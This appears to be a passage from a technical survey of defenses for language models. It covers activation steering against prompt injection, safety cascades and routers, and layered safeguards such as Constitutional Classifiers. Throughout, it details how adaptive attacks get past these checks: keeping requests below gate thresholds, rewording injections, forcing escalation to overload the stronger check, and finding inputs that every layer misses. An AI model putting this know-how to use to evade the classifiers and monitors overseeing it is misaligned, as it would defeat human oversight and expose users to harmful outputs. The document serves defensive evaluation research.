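*CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) protects AI agents against prompt injection without a risk estimator. It finds a direction associated with treating text as an instruction and subtracts a fixed amount of it from the activation of every token that a tool returns. It then rescales each activation to its original length. Because CounterSteer treats all such tokens alike, it makes no detection decision that an attacker could influence.

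On the AgentDojo benchmark, CounterSteer reduced the success rate of attacks on the open model gpt-oss-20b from 47.5% to 7.9%, and the agent kept 94.4% of its performance on ordinary tasks. In a pilot by Russinovich, AlphaSteer did worse than the fixed vector.

CounterSteer isn't a safety controller, but it is a useful comparison because an attacker has to defeat only the steering. Its fixed steering strength still sets its sensitivity, and an injection that depends less on the chosen direction may get through.

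### How the developers attacked their own defenses

Sheng and colleagues gave a standard gradient-based attack full access to the steering method and ran it for 200 steps. The model resisted 95.5% of the attacks with AlphaSteer, 79.5% with the fixed vector, and 57.5% with no defense.

The 95.5% is less convincing because the attack was weak, failing more than half the time even on the undefended model. Prompts made in advance with the same method had done about as well, with the undefended model resisting 58% of them. AlphaSteer's advantage over the fixed vector is another reason for doubt, because Sheng and colleagues designed it to reproduce that vector for harmful prompts. They argue that steering that changes with the prompt is harder to overcome. They also report that the search progressed more slowly against AlphaSteer, so a longer search might have found more successful attacks.

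BarrierSteer's developers used a published attack that optimizes prompts against the defended model. The table gives the ASR for four models at two settings of α:

| Model | Static, no defense | Static, α = 0.1 | Adaptive, no defense | Adaptive, α = 0.01 | Adaptive, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.5% | 0.0% | 70.0% | 73.0% | 53.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 51.2% | 0.8% | 74.0% | 61.3% | 19.6% |
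| Llama 2 7B | 6.1% | 1.3% | 72.0% | 18.7% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 23.9% | 0.1% | 62.0% | 24.8% | 12.7% |

Tran and colleagues say they used a setting of 0.01 for their main results, but the figures for every model except Qwen match the runs at 0.1. The two settings give very different results for Ministral. For Gemma, BarrierSteer gave no protection against the adaptive attack at 0.01, and at 0.1 the result varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 23 points.

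The static rates are low because the networks were trained on data from the same nine attack methods used in the static test, although with different harmful requests. The adaptive attack was new to the networks.

The adaptive attack seems to have succeeded for different reasons on Qwen and Gemma. On Qwen, raising α from 0.001 to 1 cut the adaptive ASR from 56.8% to 2.7%, so the networks were probably detecting the attacks but correcting them too weakly. The higher setting also made the model refuse 76.9% of safe questions. On Gemma, the adaptive ASR stayed between 53% and 73% over the same range. If B had been negative during those attacks, a push up to a thousand times stronger should have stopped more of them. The successful attacks probably kept B above zero, where BarrierSteer doesn't act at any strength. Logging B during each attack could confirm this.

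To test DiffuGuard, Li, Nie and colleagues generated attacks live with three algorithms, including the two designed for text diffusion models. Averaged over the four models, these attacks succeeded 73% of the time without a defense and 37% with DiffuGuard alone. The attacks may not have been adaptive, because the description of the main experiment doesn't specify whether the algorithms received answers from the model with or without DiffuGuard. If they received answers only from the undefended model, the attacks on DiffuGuard were static.

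Russinovich ran the widest range of attacks. One search used only the agent's outputs and tried 24 wordings in each of 18 scenarios. When the attacker wanted the agent to call a different tool, the search succeeded against CounterSteer in 3 of 18 scenarios. CounterSteer did much worse when the attacker wanted to change a parameter in a legitimate call, such as the recipient of a payment. The search then succeeded in 13 of 18 scenarios, compared with all 18 without a defense. These parameter counts include any change to the targeted value, and the attacker's exact text got through in only one scenario.

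The most effective wordings were bland corrections, whereas Russinovich had fitted the vector to injections that claimed authority. The model also seems to decide whether to adopt the attacker's parameter after it has processed the injected text. Simple classifiers could barely predict the decision from its activations on that text (0.527, where 0.5 is chance), but scored between 0.82 and 0.90 using its activations as it wrote the parameter. The search still succeeded in 11 of 18 scenarios when the defense also steered the model at that stage.

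Russinovich then gave a gradient-based attack the exact vector and its strength. It succeeded in 2 of 52 cases, but this attack was also weak, since its texts worked 22 times on the undefended model, compared with 26 for plain injections. Against altered parameters, gradient attacks did no better than plain injections, even though the search without internal access had succeeded in 13 scenarios. Athalye and colleagues list this pattern as a sign that a gradient search is failing.

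### Is a generic optimizer enough?

The case for accepting a generic optimizer as an adaptive attack is strongest for AlphaSteer. Its correction is a matrix multiplication, with no threshold or randomness to disrupt the gradient. Because the optimizer works on the whole defended model, it favors wordings that weaken the steering and make the forbidden answer more likely, without any changes specific to AlphaSteer.

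A special objective can weaken an attack. Carlini and Wagner's first custom attack on the most durable of their ten detectors failed because of its objective. Closed-loop control failed while still intervening, so an attack designed to stop the interventions would have pursued an unnecessary goal. A standard optimizer also lets readers compare defenses, and developers can't weaken it by designing it badly. A general attack was enough to raise the attack success rate against BarrierSteer on Gemma from 0% to 53%.

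CounterSteer is the best argument for requiring an attack aimed at the estimator or the steering rule. A developer who ran only the gradient attacks would have missed the weakness with altered parameters. The search that found it drew on knowledge of the defense, because it varied the same features of wording that Russinovich had used to fit the vector. BarrierSteer also has a threshold, and a gradient doesn't reflect a correction that hasn't yet started. Tramèr and colleagues also needed more than one kind of attack for the thirteen defenses they re-tested.

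If a generic optimizer beats the defended model, that is enough to show that the defense is weak. If it fails, its failure is little evidence of robustness unless the same optimizer is strong against the undefended model and someone has also tried an attack designed for that defense. By this standard, BarrierSteer's result on Gemma is conclusive evidence of weakness, but its 1.6% on Llama 2 and AlphaSteer's 95.5% are only preliminary evidence of robustness.

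CounterSteer's resistance to tool hijacking has somewhat better support, although 3 successful attacks in 18 scenarios are compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 39%. Russinovich also attacked the steering rule itself by trying to increase the magnitude of the activations on injected text, which would weaken the relative effect of the fixed push. Usable text increased the magnitude by only about 1%, whereas an artificial increase of 25% was enough to let altered parameters through again. He notes that he did not test another direct attack, which would use text optimized to have little overlap with the steering vector.

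## Gates that decide whether a stronger check runs

A steering controller such as BarrierSteer changes the answer while the model generates it. Many operators instead rely on a separate, stronger check, and save money by running it only on requests that a cheap classifier flags as suspicious. An attacker can then avoid the stronger check by keeping the request's score too low to trigger it.

### Gates, routers and cascades

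A gate compares a score with a threshold, and the result determines whether a further check runs. A cascade runs a sequence of checks or models joined by gates in a fixed order, usually from least to most computationally demanding, and can stop after any of them. A router instead chooses among several models or checks before any of them has run.

Some cascades answer questions with a small model first, then use a decision module to determine from the question and answer whether to query a larger model as well. *When Efficiency Backfires* (Sun, Chen and Li, 2026) cites savings of up to 98.3% for FrugalGPT, an early design of this kind, compared with using one strong model for everything.

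In a cascade of safety checks, a single generator writes the answer, and the checks decide only whether the user gets it. Many cascades have two thresholds, as Jev's tiers do, and run the more compute-intensive check only on requests that score between them. The classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers++* also form a cascade.

Users have opposite reasons to attack gates that choose between models and gates that trigger safety checks. A user who pays a flat price for answers may want every question to reach the large model, while a user with a forbidden request wants to avoid the stronger check.

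### The miss rate of a safety cascade

Consider a gate that can only pass a request or escalate it, meaning send it on to the strong check. A harmful request gets through if the gate doesn't escalate it, or if the gate does and the strong check misses it:

miss rate = P(not escalated) + P(escalated) × P(strong check misses it, given escalation)

All these probabilities are for harmful requests only. In this invented example, an attacker finds wordings that the gate escalates less often:

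| Harmful requests escalated | Missed by the strong check | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2% | 5% + 95% × 2% = 6.9% |
| 40% | 2% | 60% + 40% × 2% = 60.8% |
| 40% | 0% | 60% |

The miss rate rises from 6.9% to 60.8%, although the strong check is as good as before. Replacing it with a perfect one would lower the new rate by less than a percentage point. An evaluator who tested only the strong check would report a 2% miss rate in both cases.

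The last term in the formula has to be measured on escalated requests. A strong check's miss rate on all harmful requests can be quite different, because the gate selects which requests reach the check. As with a single gate, the generator's own refusals can make the attack success rate (ASR) lower than the miss rate.

As the formula shows, the strong check can't catch anything the gate passed, so adding it never results in fewer misses than blocking everything the gate flags. It is useful because it releases the harmless requests among the flagged ones, which lets the operator set the gate's threshold much lower.

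### A cascade that missed 60% without an attacker

*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta et al., 2026) presents GuardChain, a safety cascade with three stages. The first is a list of suspicious text patterns. The second is a lightweight classifier that scores prompts by their words and character strings. The third is Mamba-130M, a small neural network that needs a graphics processor. The classifier blocks prompts that score above 0.65, passes those below 0.35 and escalates the rest to Mamba.

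In one test, Majhi and colleagues trained the lightweight classifier on four collections of jailbreaks and tested the cascade on five others, which contained 3,196 harmful prompts. The cascade missed 1,910 of them (59.8%), while Mamba alone missed about 80 (2.5%). Mamba would therefore have caught at least 1,830 of the prompts the cascade missed, but it never received them.

The classifier gives almost no weight to words that were missing from its training data, so it often scored new kinds of attack as clearly harmless rather than uncertain. Majhi and colleagues call this "confident miscalibration". It is a serious problem for any gate that escalates only uncertain cases, because the gate's mistakes are then concentrated among the prompts that never reach the stronger check.

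The comparison makes Mamba look somewhat better than it is. Its training data may have included prompts from the five test collections, and it flagged 42 of the 100 harmless prompts in the test, while the cascade flagged 7. Running Mamba on every prompt would have caught far more attacks but also annoyed many more users.

### A learned router that escalated too little

Majhi and colleagues also tried replacing the fixed escalation band with a learned router, a small model that uses the lightweight classifier's score and five simple features of the text, such as its length, to estimate whether escalation is worthwhile. They report F1, which combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and has a maximum of 1.

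On familiar prompts, the router had an F1 of 0.980, slightly better than the fixed band's 0.971, and it escalated only 1.1% of them. When the prompts were disguised with random misspellings and invisible characters, the router's F1 fell to 0.31, compared with 0.39 for the fixed band. The router escalated only 0.4% of the disguised prompts, while the fixed band escalated 7.3%.

The router was trained on undisguised prompts, on which the lightweight classifier is usually right when it is confident. It therefore accepted confident scores on disguised text too, where many of them were wrong. Widening the fixed band raised F1 but sent more prompts to the last stage. At the widest setting, F1 reached 0.65 and 34.4% of prompts went to that stage.

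Nobody designed these disguises to fool the router, so the test was static. An attacker who could see which prompts the router escalated would probably do more damage.

### Shifted inputs in Gemini's probes

Google uses a much cheaper kind of gate for requests about hacking. A probe is a small classifier that reads the activations the model computes anyway, and it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as asking another language model for a verdict. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested several designs, most of them trained only on short prompts and conversations. They compared the probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model that they had instructed to act as a classifier. The table shows the share of attacks that each one missed:

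| Classifier | Short attacks | Attacks inside very long prompts | Attacks rewritten as narratives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple linear probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% |
| New design chosen for further tests | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% |

The first two probes look acceptable on short attacks but nearly useless when an attacker buries the same kind of request in a huge amount of code. The new design solves that problem, but it still missed more than twice as many rewritten attacks as Flash.

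These figures are for classifiers used alone. A cascade's miss rate also depends on how low the first classifier scored the attacks it missed. Suppose an operator used the attention probe as a gate in front of Flash. If all the attacks the probe missed in long prompts scored below the gate's lower threshold, the cascade would miss at least 87.9% of attacks in long prompts, although Flash alone misses 6.1%. If most of the missed attacks scored just above that threshold, they would go to Flash, which would catch nearly all of them. An evaluator therefore needs the gate's scores on unusual inputs as well as its error rate.

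Kramár and colleagues call the rewritten prompts "adaptive red teaming", but the attack in their main test was static because a language model rewrote each request once instead of refining it over repeated attempts. They acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

### Why a cascade can be worse than its best model

Sun, Chen and Li studied cascades of answering models, but their analysis also applies to safety checks. They compare a cascade with its last and strongest model used alone. Questions that reach this model get the same answer either way, so they cancel out. Only questions that stop earlier can make a difference:

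P(cascade wrong) − P(strongest wrong) = sum over earlier stages i of P(stop at i) × [P(model i wrong, given stop at i) − P(strongest wrong, given stop at i)]

If the strongest model is at least as accurate as each earlier model on the questions that stop there, and more accurate at one or more stages, the cascade must make more errors than the strongest model alone. This is true even without an attack. Sun and colleagues consider the assumption mild, but one of their own cascades violates it:

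| Test | Weak model correct | Strong model correct | Cascade correct | Stop-or-escalate decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 48.0% | 76.0% | 78.0% | 86.5% |
| Under attack | 16.0% | 63.0% | 21.0% | 18.0% |

On ordinary questions, the cascade did slightly better than the strong model. The decision module must have been good at recognizing when the weak model was right, including on some questions the strong model would have got wrong.

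The attack lowered the strong model's accuracy by 13 points and the cascade's by 57. The cascade had been more accurate than the strong model alone, but under attack it was 42 points less accurate. On at least 42% of all questions, the cascade must therefore have returned a wrong answer from the weak model when the strong model would have answered correctly.

An attack can widen the gap in error rate between a cascade and its strong model alone by causing a routing shift, in which more questions stop at a weak stage, or by increasing the difference in accuracy between the two models on the questions that stop there. Suppose half the questions stop early, and on those the weak model is wrong 10% of the time and the strong model 6%. The cascade's overall error rate is then 2 percentage points higher than the strong model's. If an attack makes 90% of questions stop early and changes nothing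 else, the gap grows to 3.6 points. If half still stop early but the error rates on them rise to 60% and 16%, it grows to 22 points.

For a safety cascade, "wrong" means letting a harmful request through. A gate that passes a harmful request is always wrong about it, so the cascade's miss rate exceeds the strong check's by P(not escalated) × P(strong check would have caught it). The gate in the earlier example escalates 40% of harmful requests. If the strong check would also miss 2% of the requests that weren't escalated, the difference is 60% × 98%, or 58.8 points, which matches the cascade's 60.8% minus the strong check's 2%.

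### How large the effect was

Sun and colleagues tested 33 cascades built from 12 language models on nine benchmarks. Their attacks lowered accuracy by up to 84.6%, raised token cost by up to 148.9% and increased running time by up to 108.9%. The percentages are relative to the starting value, so a fall from 78.0% to 21.0% counts as 73.1%.

The attack reduced accuracy most when it made the cascade stop early with wrong answers, which usually saved money. The opposite version, which made the cascade escalate, caused the largest increase in cost. Intermediate versions did some of both. In one case, accuracy fell from 78% to 50% while token cost rose by 37%.

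The attacks also worked, though less well, on cascades that Sun and colleagues had not used to develop them. They reduced the accuracy of one cascade of commercial models from 93.5% to 74.0%, while the strong model alone fell only from 94.5% to 89.0%. Adding random text to the questions also lowered accuracy noticeably, which suggests that some of the weakness comes from poor handling of unusual inputs. On a jailbreak benchmark, attacks succeeded considerably more often against cascades than against the strong model alone.

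### Routers and control-plane integrity

*Rerouting LLM Routers* (Shafran, Schuster and colleagues, 2025) borrows the term "control plane" from computer networking for the software that decides which models handle a query. The operator has a policy for this software, such as sending at most half of all queries to the expensive model. Control-plane integrity means users can't make the system violate this policy through how they write their queries.

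This property differs from the robustness of the models, because an attacker may change which model writes an answer even when the answer itself is ordinary. Shafran and colleagues note that attackers might use the same methods to keep harmful content away from the classifier meant to catch it, but they leave that case to future work.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RerouteGuard*, measured something close to it. They used 250 harmful prompts and four routers that choose between GPT-4o and the weaker model Mixtral 8x7B. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 10.4% of the prompts and Mixtral to 76.0%. Each router initially sent about half the prompts to Mixtral. The table shows the effect of an attack that could see the router's scores:

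| Router | Prompts sent to Mixtral under attack | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | 96.2% | 42.8% | 73.4% |
| Similarity to past queries | 72.6% | 45.2% | 58.9% |
| BERT classifier | 61.4% | 45.2% | 52.4% |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 47.8% | 40.4% | 39.5% |

The attack on the matrix factorization router worked almost entirely through routing shift. If each model behaved as it did before the attack, sending 96.2% of the prompts to Mixtral and the rest to GPT-4o should make 73.5% of the answers harmful. Zhang and colleagues measured 73.4%. The attack sent most prompts to Mixtral, which refused less often, and apparently made neither model more likely to comply.

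The Llama router seems to have resisted the score-based attack, but probably only because the attack was poorly suited to it. An attack that used no information from the router sent 67.0% of the prompts to Mixtral and raised harmful answers to 50.8%. This resembles one of the signs of a failing search that Athalye and colleagues describe.

### Two correct guarantees and a false one

Using only checks with mathematical guarantees might avoid these problems. Researchers have developed certificates for image classifiers. A certificate is a claim that no change to a particular picture within a fixed distance can alter its label. A certifier is sound if it never issues a false certificate.

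Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, studied cascades of classifiers that each have a sound certifier. The cascade returns the label from the first classifier that can certify its answer and passes on that classifier's certificate as its own. If none can, it returns the last classifier's label without a certificate. Mangal and colleagues proved that the cascade's certificates can be false even when every classifier's certificates are true.

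An invented example with two classifiers, A and B, shows why. Each input is a single number, which an attacker can change by up to 1. The cascade runs A first. A labels everything above −0.5 "harmless", and B labels everything below 1.5 "harmful". Each classifier can certify its label if the input is more than 1 away from that classifier's boundary.

| Input | Classifier A | Classifier B | Cascade |
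|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Harmless, not certified | Harmful, certified | Harmful, certified |
| 0.8 | Harmless, certified | Harmful, not certified | Harmless, certified |

At 0, A is too close to its boundary to give a certificate, so the cascade uses B's. B's certificate is correct, because B still outputs "harmful" at 0.8. But at 0.8 A can certify its own answer, so the cascade uses A instead and the label changes to "harmless". Both classifiers' certificates are correct, but the one the cascade gave at 0 does not hold for the cascade as a whole, because neither certificate covers the choice of classifier.

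This happens with real models too. Mangal and colleagues attacked published cascades for handwritten digits and small photographs. They found successful attacks for up to 88% of the images that a cascade had classified correctly and certified. One cascade had a claimed certified accuracy of 97% but was 11% accurate under attack. In almost every experiment, the cascade's accuracy under attack was lower than the certified accuracy of its best single member.

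A weighted vote among the same classifiers preserves soundness if it uses a suitable rule for issuing certificates. However, it requires running every classifier on every input, which is the computation a cascade is meant to avoid.

### Forcing escalation

An attacker can also try to make a gate escalate too often. Shafran and colleagues found that adding one fixed piece of text to every query moved 73% to 100% of the queries meant for the weak model to the strong one, across four routers and three benchmarks. The answers were usually as good as before, and they improved on school mathematics problems because the strong model is better at them.

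They describe an attacker who wants to run up the operator's costs, which they treat as a kind of denial of service, and a customer who wants the expensive model at the cheap model's price.

Forcing escalation was usually easier than avoiding it. On the mathematics problems, Zhang and colleagues' score-based attack moved queries from the weak model to the strong one in 86% to 99% of cases, depending on the router, and from the strong model to the weak one in 10% to 95%. They suggest that any added text tends to make a query look more complex. This explanation applies only to routers that estimate difficulty, so it gives no reason to think that a gate estimating risk would be hard to avoid.

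A gate can escalate too often even without an attacker. GuardChain's fixed band escalated 99.5% of prompts in a test of toxic language, because the classifier's best threshold for toxicity was far from the middle of the band. When Shafran and colleagues set their routers' thresholds using chat questions, the routers sent about 98% of queries from two other benchmarks to the strong model. In both cases, the operator would have paid for nearly all the expensive calls the gate was meant to avoid.

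A flood of escalated requests can overload the strong check in a safety cascade as well as raise costs. Suppose a service gets 1,000 requests a second, nearly all harmless, and its gate escalates 5% of the harmless ones, or about 50 a second. The strong check can handle 100 a second. If an attacker adds 150 suspicious-looking requests a second and the gate escalates them all, the strong check receives about 200 and can handle only half of them.

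The operator has to decide what happens to the remaining escalated requests. If the system lets them through, the miss rate in the earlier example rises from 6.9% to 53.5%, because half of the escalated attacks go unchecked. If the system blocks them, about 25 harmless requests a second fail. Holding them in a queue only delays the choice, because the queue keeps growing. The attacker can cause this with text that looks suspicious but contains no forbidden content.

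An attacker could harm third parties more directly. Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who intercepts other people's queries and adds text to them. If the target is an AI agent that reads web pages or shared documents, the attacker might only have to put the text in one that the agent will read. If the system uses a safety gate, the added text could cause a needless refusal instead of a larger bill.

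### Filters and monitoring

Operators can try to filter out the added text. Shafran and colleagues considered a filter that looks for improbable strings of words, since their basic attack produced gibberish. They then adapted the attack to produce more natural text, which got past the filter and still worked.

Sun and colleagues tried three filters on one cascade. The most effective filter, at its strictest setting, stopped 76.5% to 81% of attacks but also altered 45.5% of harmless inputs. A gentler filter altered 6.5% of harmless inputs but stopped only about a quarter of the attacks. Nobody had adapted the attacks to these filters, so even the better figures are optimistic.

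Zhang and colleagues trained a detector to run ahead of the router. They report that it catches over 99% of existing rerouting attacks, with an average false positive rate below 2.5%. The detector is another gate that reads the attacker's text, so it needs the same adaptive testing as the router.

Monitoring takes fewer resources. Shafran and colleagues suggest looking for users whose queries reach the strong model unusually often, and Sun and colleagues recommend watching for abnormal escalation patterns. This should work fairly well against people who force escalation, since they have to do it often to cause much damage. It is much less useful against people who avoid escalation, because their requests look like the ordinary traffic that the gate passes and they may want only one success.

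### What else the same money would buy

The best argument for gates is that most operators can't afford to run their strongest check on everything. Kramár and colleagues note that monitoring every exchange with a comparably capable model could double the cost of a service. An operator who would otherwise run only a cheap check may still be better off with a cascade that an attacker can partly bypass.

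Their results support this. A probe combined with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost. The uncertainty is large, and the error bars overlap for most of the combinations they tried. Their error measure also weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so a lower error does not necessarily mean fewer missed attacks. GuardChain saved less in the test on new jailbreak collections, costing an estimated $3.58 per million prompts, compared with $6.80 for running Mamba on all of them.

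The invented scores used earlier to explain thresholds show how much a gate can gain. With 1,000 harmless requests and 100 attacks, a gate at a threshold of 0.5 flags 60 harmless requests and 94 attacks. Suppose a strong check reviews these 154 requests, misses 2% of the attacks and wrongly blocks 10% of the harmless requests. To keep false positives about as low without the strong check, the operator would have to block only requests that score 0.9 or more. The last column assumes that attackers reword their requests so that every attack scores 0.2 lower, and that the strong check is unaffected:

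| Arrangement | Harmless requests blocked | Attacks missed | Attacks missed after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap check alone, threshold 0.9 | 0.5% | 40% | 100% |
| Gate at 0.5, then strong check | 0.6% | 7.9% | 16.7% |

The cascade is far better in both cases. The strong check lets the operator use a low threshold, so attackers have to push scores down further before many requests escape review. But if attackers could lower every score by 0.4, the cascade would miss at least 40% of attacks.

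An operator can therefore defend a gate as the best use of a limited budget, but not by citing the strong check's results as if they described the whole system. In this example, the strong check misses 2% of the attacks it reviews, while the cascade misses 7.9% even when no one tries to fool the gate. Measuring how far attackers can lower the gate's scores requires tests with attacks aimed at the gate. Where a single miss could be disastrous, the operator may have to lower the threshold until most requests in that area reach the strong check, and the gate then saves very little.

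## When several layers protect better than one

The strong check in a cascade can't stop a request that the gate never passes to it. An operator can avoid this problem by running several checks on every request and letting any one of them block it. Engineers call this defense in depth. It works best when the layers miss different attacks, but layers often miss the same ones, and an attacker can look for a request that gets past them all.

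### The argument, premise by premise

The case for defense in depth assumes that no single safeguard is reliable enough when a failure could be catastrophic. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, argue that this is true of every known AI safety technique, and the results of adaptive attacks on published defenses support their argument.

The next premise is that harm occurs only if every layer fails at once. The psychologist James Reason compared layers to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes must line up before anything passes through. The comparison assumes that every layer is present. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes a company risk report disclosing that one layer was missing from those chats, so an attacker would not have had to defeat it.

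The argument also assumes that the layers fail independently, meaning that a miss by one layer doesn't make a miss by another more likely. If three independent layers each miss 10% of attacks, only 0.1% of attacks get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they all miss the same attacks, the combined rate stays at 10%, and two of the layers add nothing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the same multiplication and criticizes people for recommending layers without saying how much each one contributes.

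Most real layers fall between these extremes. For two layers that miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the same attacks, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the share that both miss as

p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here ρ is the correlation between the two layers' errors. If each layer misses 10% of attacks, 1% get past both when ρ is 0, 5.5% when it is 0.5, and 10% when it is 1. When ρ is 0.5, the second layer still stops almost half of the attacks the first one misses.

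False alarms also accumulate when any layer can block a request. Three layers that each block 1% of harmless requests together block almost 3% if their false alarms are independent. To get back to 1%, the operator has to make each layer less sensitive. Suppose each layer then misses 15% of attacks instead of 10%. The three together miss 0.3% if their misses are independent, but 15% if their misses coincide, which is worse than the 10% missed by one layer at its original setting.

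### Why different layers miss the same requests

Layers can fail together even if they have nothing in common, because some attacks are harder to detect than others. Suppose 80% of attacks are easy and each layer misses 1% of them, while the other 20% are hard and each layer misses 46%. Each layer then misses 10% overall. Even if the layers' errors are independent within each group, three layers together miss about 1.9% of attacks, almost twenty times the 0.1% expected from multiplying their overall miss rates. An attacker who sends only hard attacks gets 9.7% of them through.

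Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this overlap for checks on the actions of AI agents, such as deleting a database. One layer was a set of 174 rules that look for patterns in the text of the action. The others were language models acting as judges. The table shows the results for 560 actions that the checks should have stopped:

| Pair of layers | Missed by each | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
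|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Yang converts such results into the number of independent layers that would miss the same share of actions. For the two judges this is ln(0.052) / ln(0.105), or about 1.3, so the second judge added about a third of a layer. The rules and the judge together were equivalent to about two layers. The misses of judges from different companies overlapped almost as much as those of judges from the same company. A pair from OpenAI and DeepSeek was equivalent to 1.26 layers under a stricter count that treats referring an action to a human as a miss.

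A layer's own accuracy was a poor guide to what it added. By the stricter count, extra rules for cloud services lowered the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but they caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed.

Yang did not use adaptive attacks and warns that someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. The rules also missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in one collection about cloud services and similar systems, which the rules weren't written to cover. On another team's collection, the rules and a judge were only about halfway between full overlap and independence. The finding that rules complement judges is encouraging, but it holds better in some settings than in others.

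### One input is enough

These miss rates are averages over a fixed set of attacks. An attacker needs only one input that every layer misses and that still produces the forbidden result. Security therefore depends on whether such an input exists and how hard it is to find.

If three independent layers together let through 0.1% of a collection of attacks, an attacker who picks from it at random needs about 700 attempts for a 50% chance of success. An attacker who uses the result of each attempt to choose the next can need far fewer.

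In *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), He, Wei and colleagues tested whether several weak defenses for image classifiers combine into a strong one. They assumed an attacker with white-box access and measured how much the attacker had to change a picture. They calculated this distortion as the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with each color value on a scale from 0 to 1.

Two of the combinations had components designed to work together. Feature squeezing runs the classifier on the original picture, on a copy with fewer colors and on a smoothed copy, and raises an alarm if the answers differ too much. Its developers reported 99.74% accuracy in telling ordinary pictures from static attacks. The other combines a general classifier with specialists that each recognize only some categories. He and colleagues also combined three detectors that different teams had built separately,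 and rejected a picture if any of them raised an alarm.

| Combined defense | Pictures | Distortion with no defense | Distortion with the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | digits | 1.38 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | color photographs | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| Specialists | digits | 1.38 | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | color photographs | 0.11 | 0.18 |

The attacks on feature squeezing and the specialists succeeded on every picture, and the changes to the photographs were still invisible. Combining defenses did force attackers to make larger changes, but one component often accounted for most of the increase. On images of digits, reducing the number of colors alone raised the distortion to 3.86, and adding the smoothed copy raised it only to 4.76.

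On photographs, fooling the combination took less distortion than fooling color reduction alone (0.60 versus 0.95). This is odd, because a picture that fools the combination should usually fool each part too. The search against color reduction probably missed the smallest change that works, so color reduction may help less than it appears to.

He and colleagues also checked whether pictures made to fool one detector fooled the others. Pictures made to fool the first detector, which was trained on ordinary and altered images, fooled the second 43% of the time and the third 96%. Pictures made to fool the third fooled the other two only 21% and 18% of the time. This low transfer from the third detector did not make the combination secure, because an attacker can search for a picture that fools all three.

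### Seven safeguards around one language model

Alotaibi and Ahmed ran a similar test on Vicuna-7B, a small open language model. They tested seven safeguards one at a time and then together, optimizing their attacks against each arrangement. They used 100 forbidden requests, and the attacks succeeded 74% of the time when the model had no safeguard.

One safeguard accounted for nearly all of the reduction in attack success. A guard model that classifies prompts and answers lowered the attack success rate (ASR) to 3.0%, and all seven safeguards together lowered it to 2.3%, a difference that chance could explain. Without the guard model, the other six lowered the rate to 57.3%, compared with 64.7% for the best of them alone. None of the four pairs that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested did better than its stronger member alone.

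They also compared the six-layer result with a prediction based on the separate tests. The prediction was 47.3%, the share of requests on which the attacks on each safeguard alone had all succeeded. Attacks on the full stack succeeded ten percentage points more often. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between the safeguards, but luck in the search may explain part of it. By their figures, one run against the unprotected model succeeds on 74% of requests, but two independent runs would both succeed on only about 67%. Requiring six separate runs to succeed therefore lowers the prediction even if the safeguards do nothing.

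The results for harmless prompts are better evidence of interactions because they don't depend on a search. The model alone refused 8% of harmless prompts that resembled the forbidden ones. When the seven safeguards were tested separately, 60% of these prompts were refused by at least one of them. The full stack refused 83%, including 23 prompts that no safeguard had refused alone. Some of the safeguards change the prompt or the model's instructions, which affects how the rest of the stack responds. On a second collection of harmless prompts, the full stack refused 398 of 400.

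Even the guard model's 3.0% attack success rate depended on the attacker. A different attack method succeeded 19% of the time with about a thirtieth of the search effort. An operator who relied on the first test would have believed that the guard model was nearly perfect.

Vicuna is an old model, and several of the safeguards were so weak that they blocked almost nothing under attack. The study therefore provides little evidence about combining layers that are strong individually.

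### How Constitutional Classifiers fit together

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are stronger layers, and the company has published detailed results for four versions. They are meant to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The older version used two classifiers, one for the user's prompt and a smaller one for the model's answer.

Each classifier saw only half of the conversation, so both could miss a problem that was obvious from the whole. A prompt might look harmless until the model began to answer it, and the answer might look harmless to a classifier that hadn't seen the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could exploit this gap in how the classifiers were arranged.

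An exchange classifier replaced the pair. It first reads the prompt, then checks the answer in batches as the model writes it, with the prompt as context. This took 50% more compute than the older version because a larger model now read the answers.

To save money, Cunningham and colleagues built a two-stage cascade. A classifier about one third the size of the main one screens all traffic and sends roughly 10% of it to the main classifier. If running the main classifier on all traffic costs 1, the first stage costs about 0.33 and the second about 0.10, so the first stage accounts for some 77% of the cascade's cost. They set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks.

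The final version replaces the first stage with a probe that reads the activations of the protected model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. At each token it computes

probability of harm = sigmoid(w · activations + b)

The weights w and the constant b come from training. For a mid-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. Running even a small separate language model takes about 8 billion.

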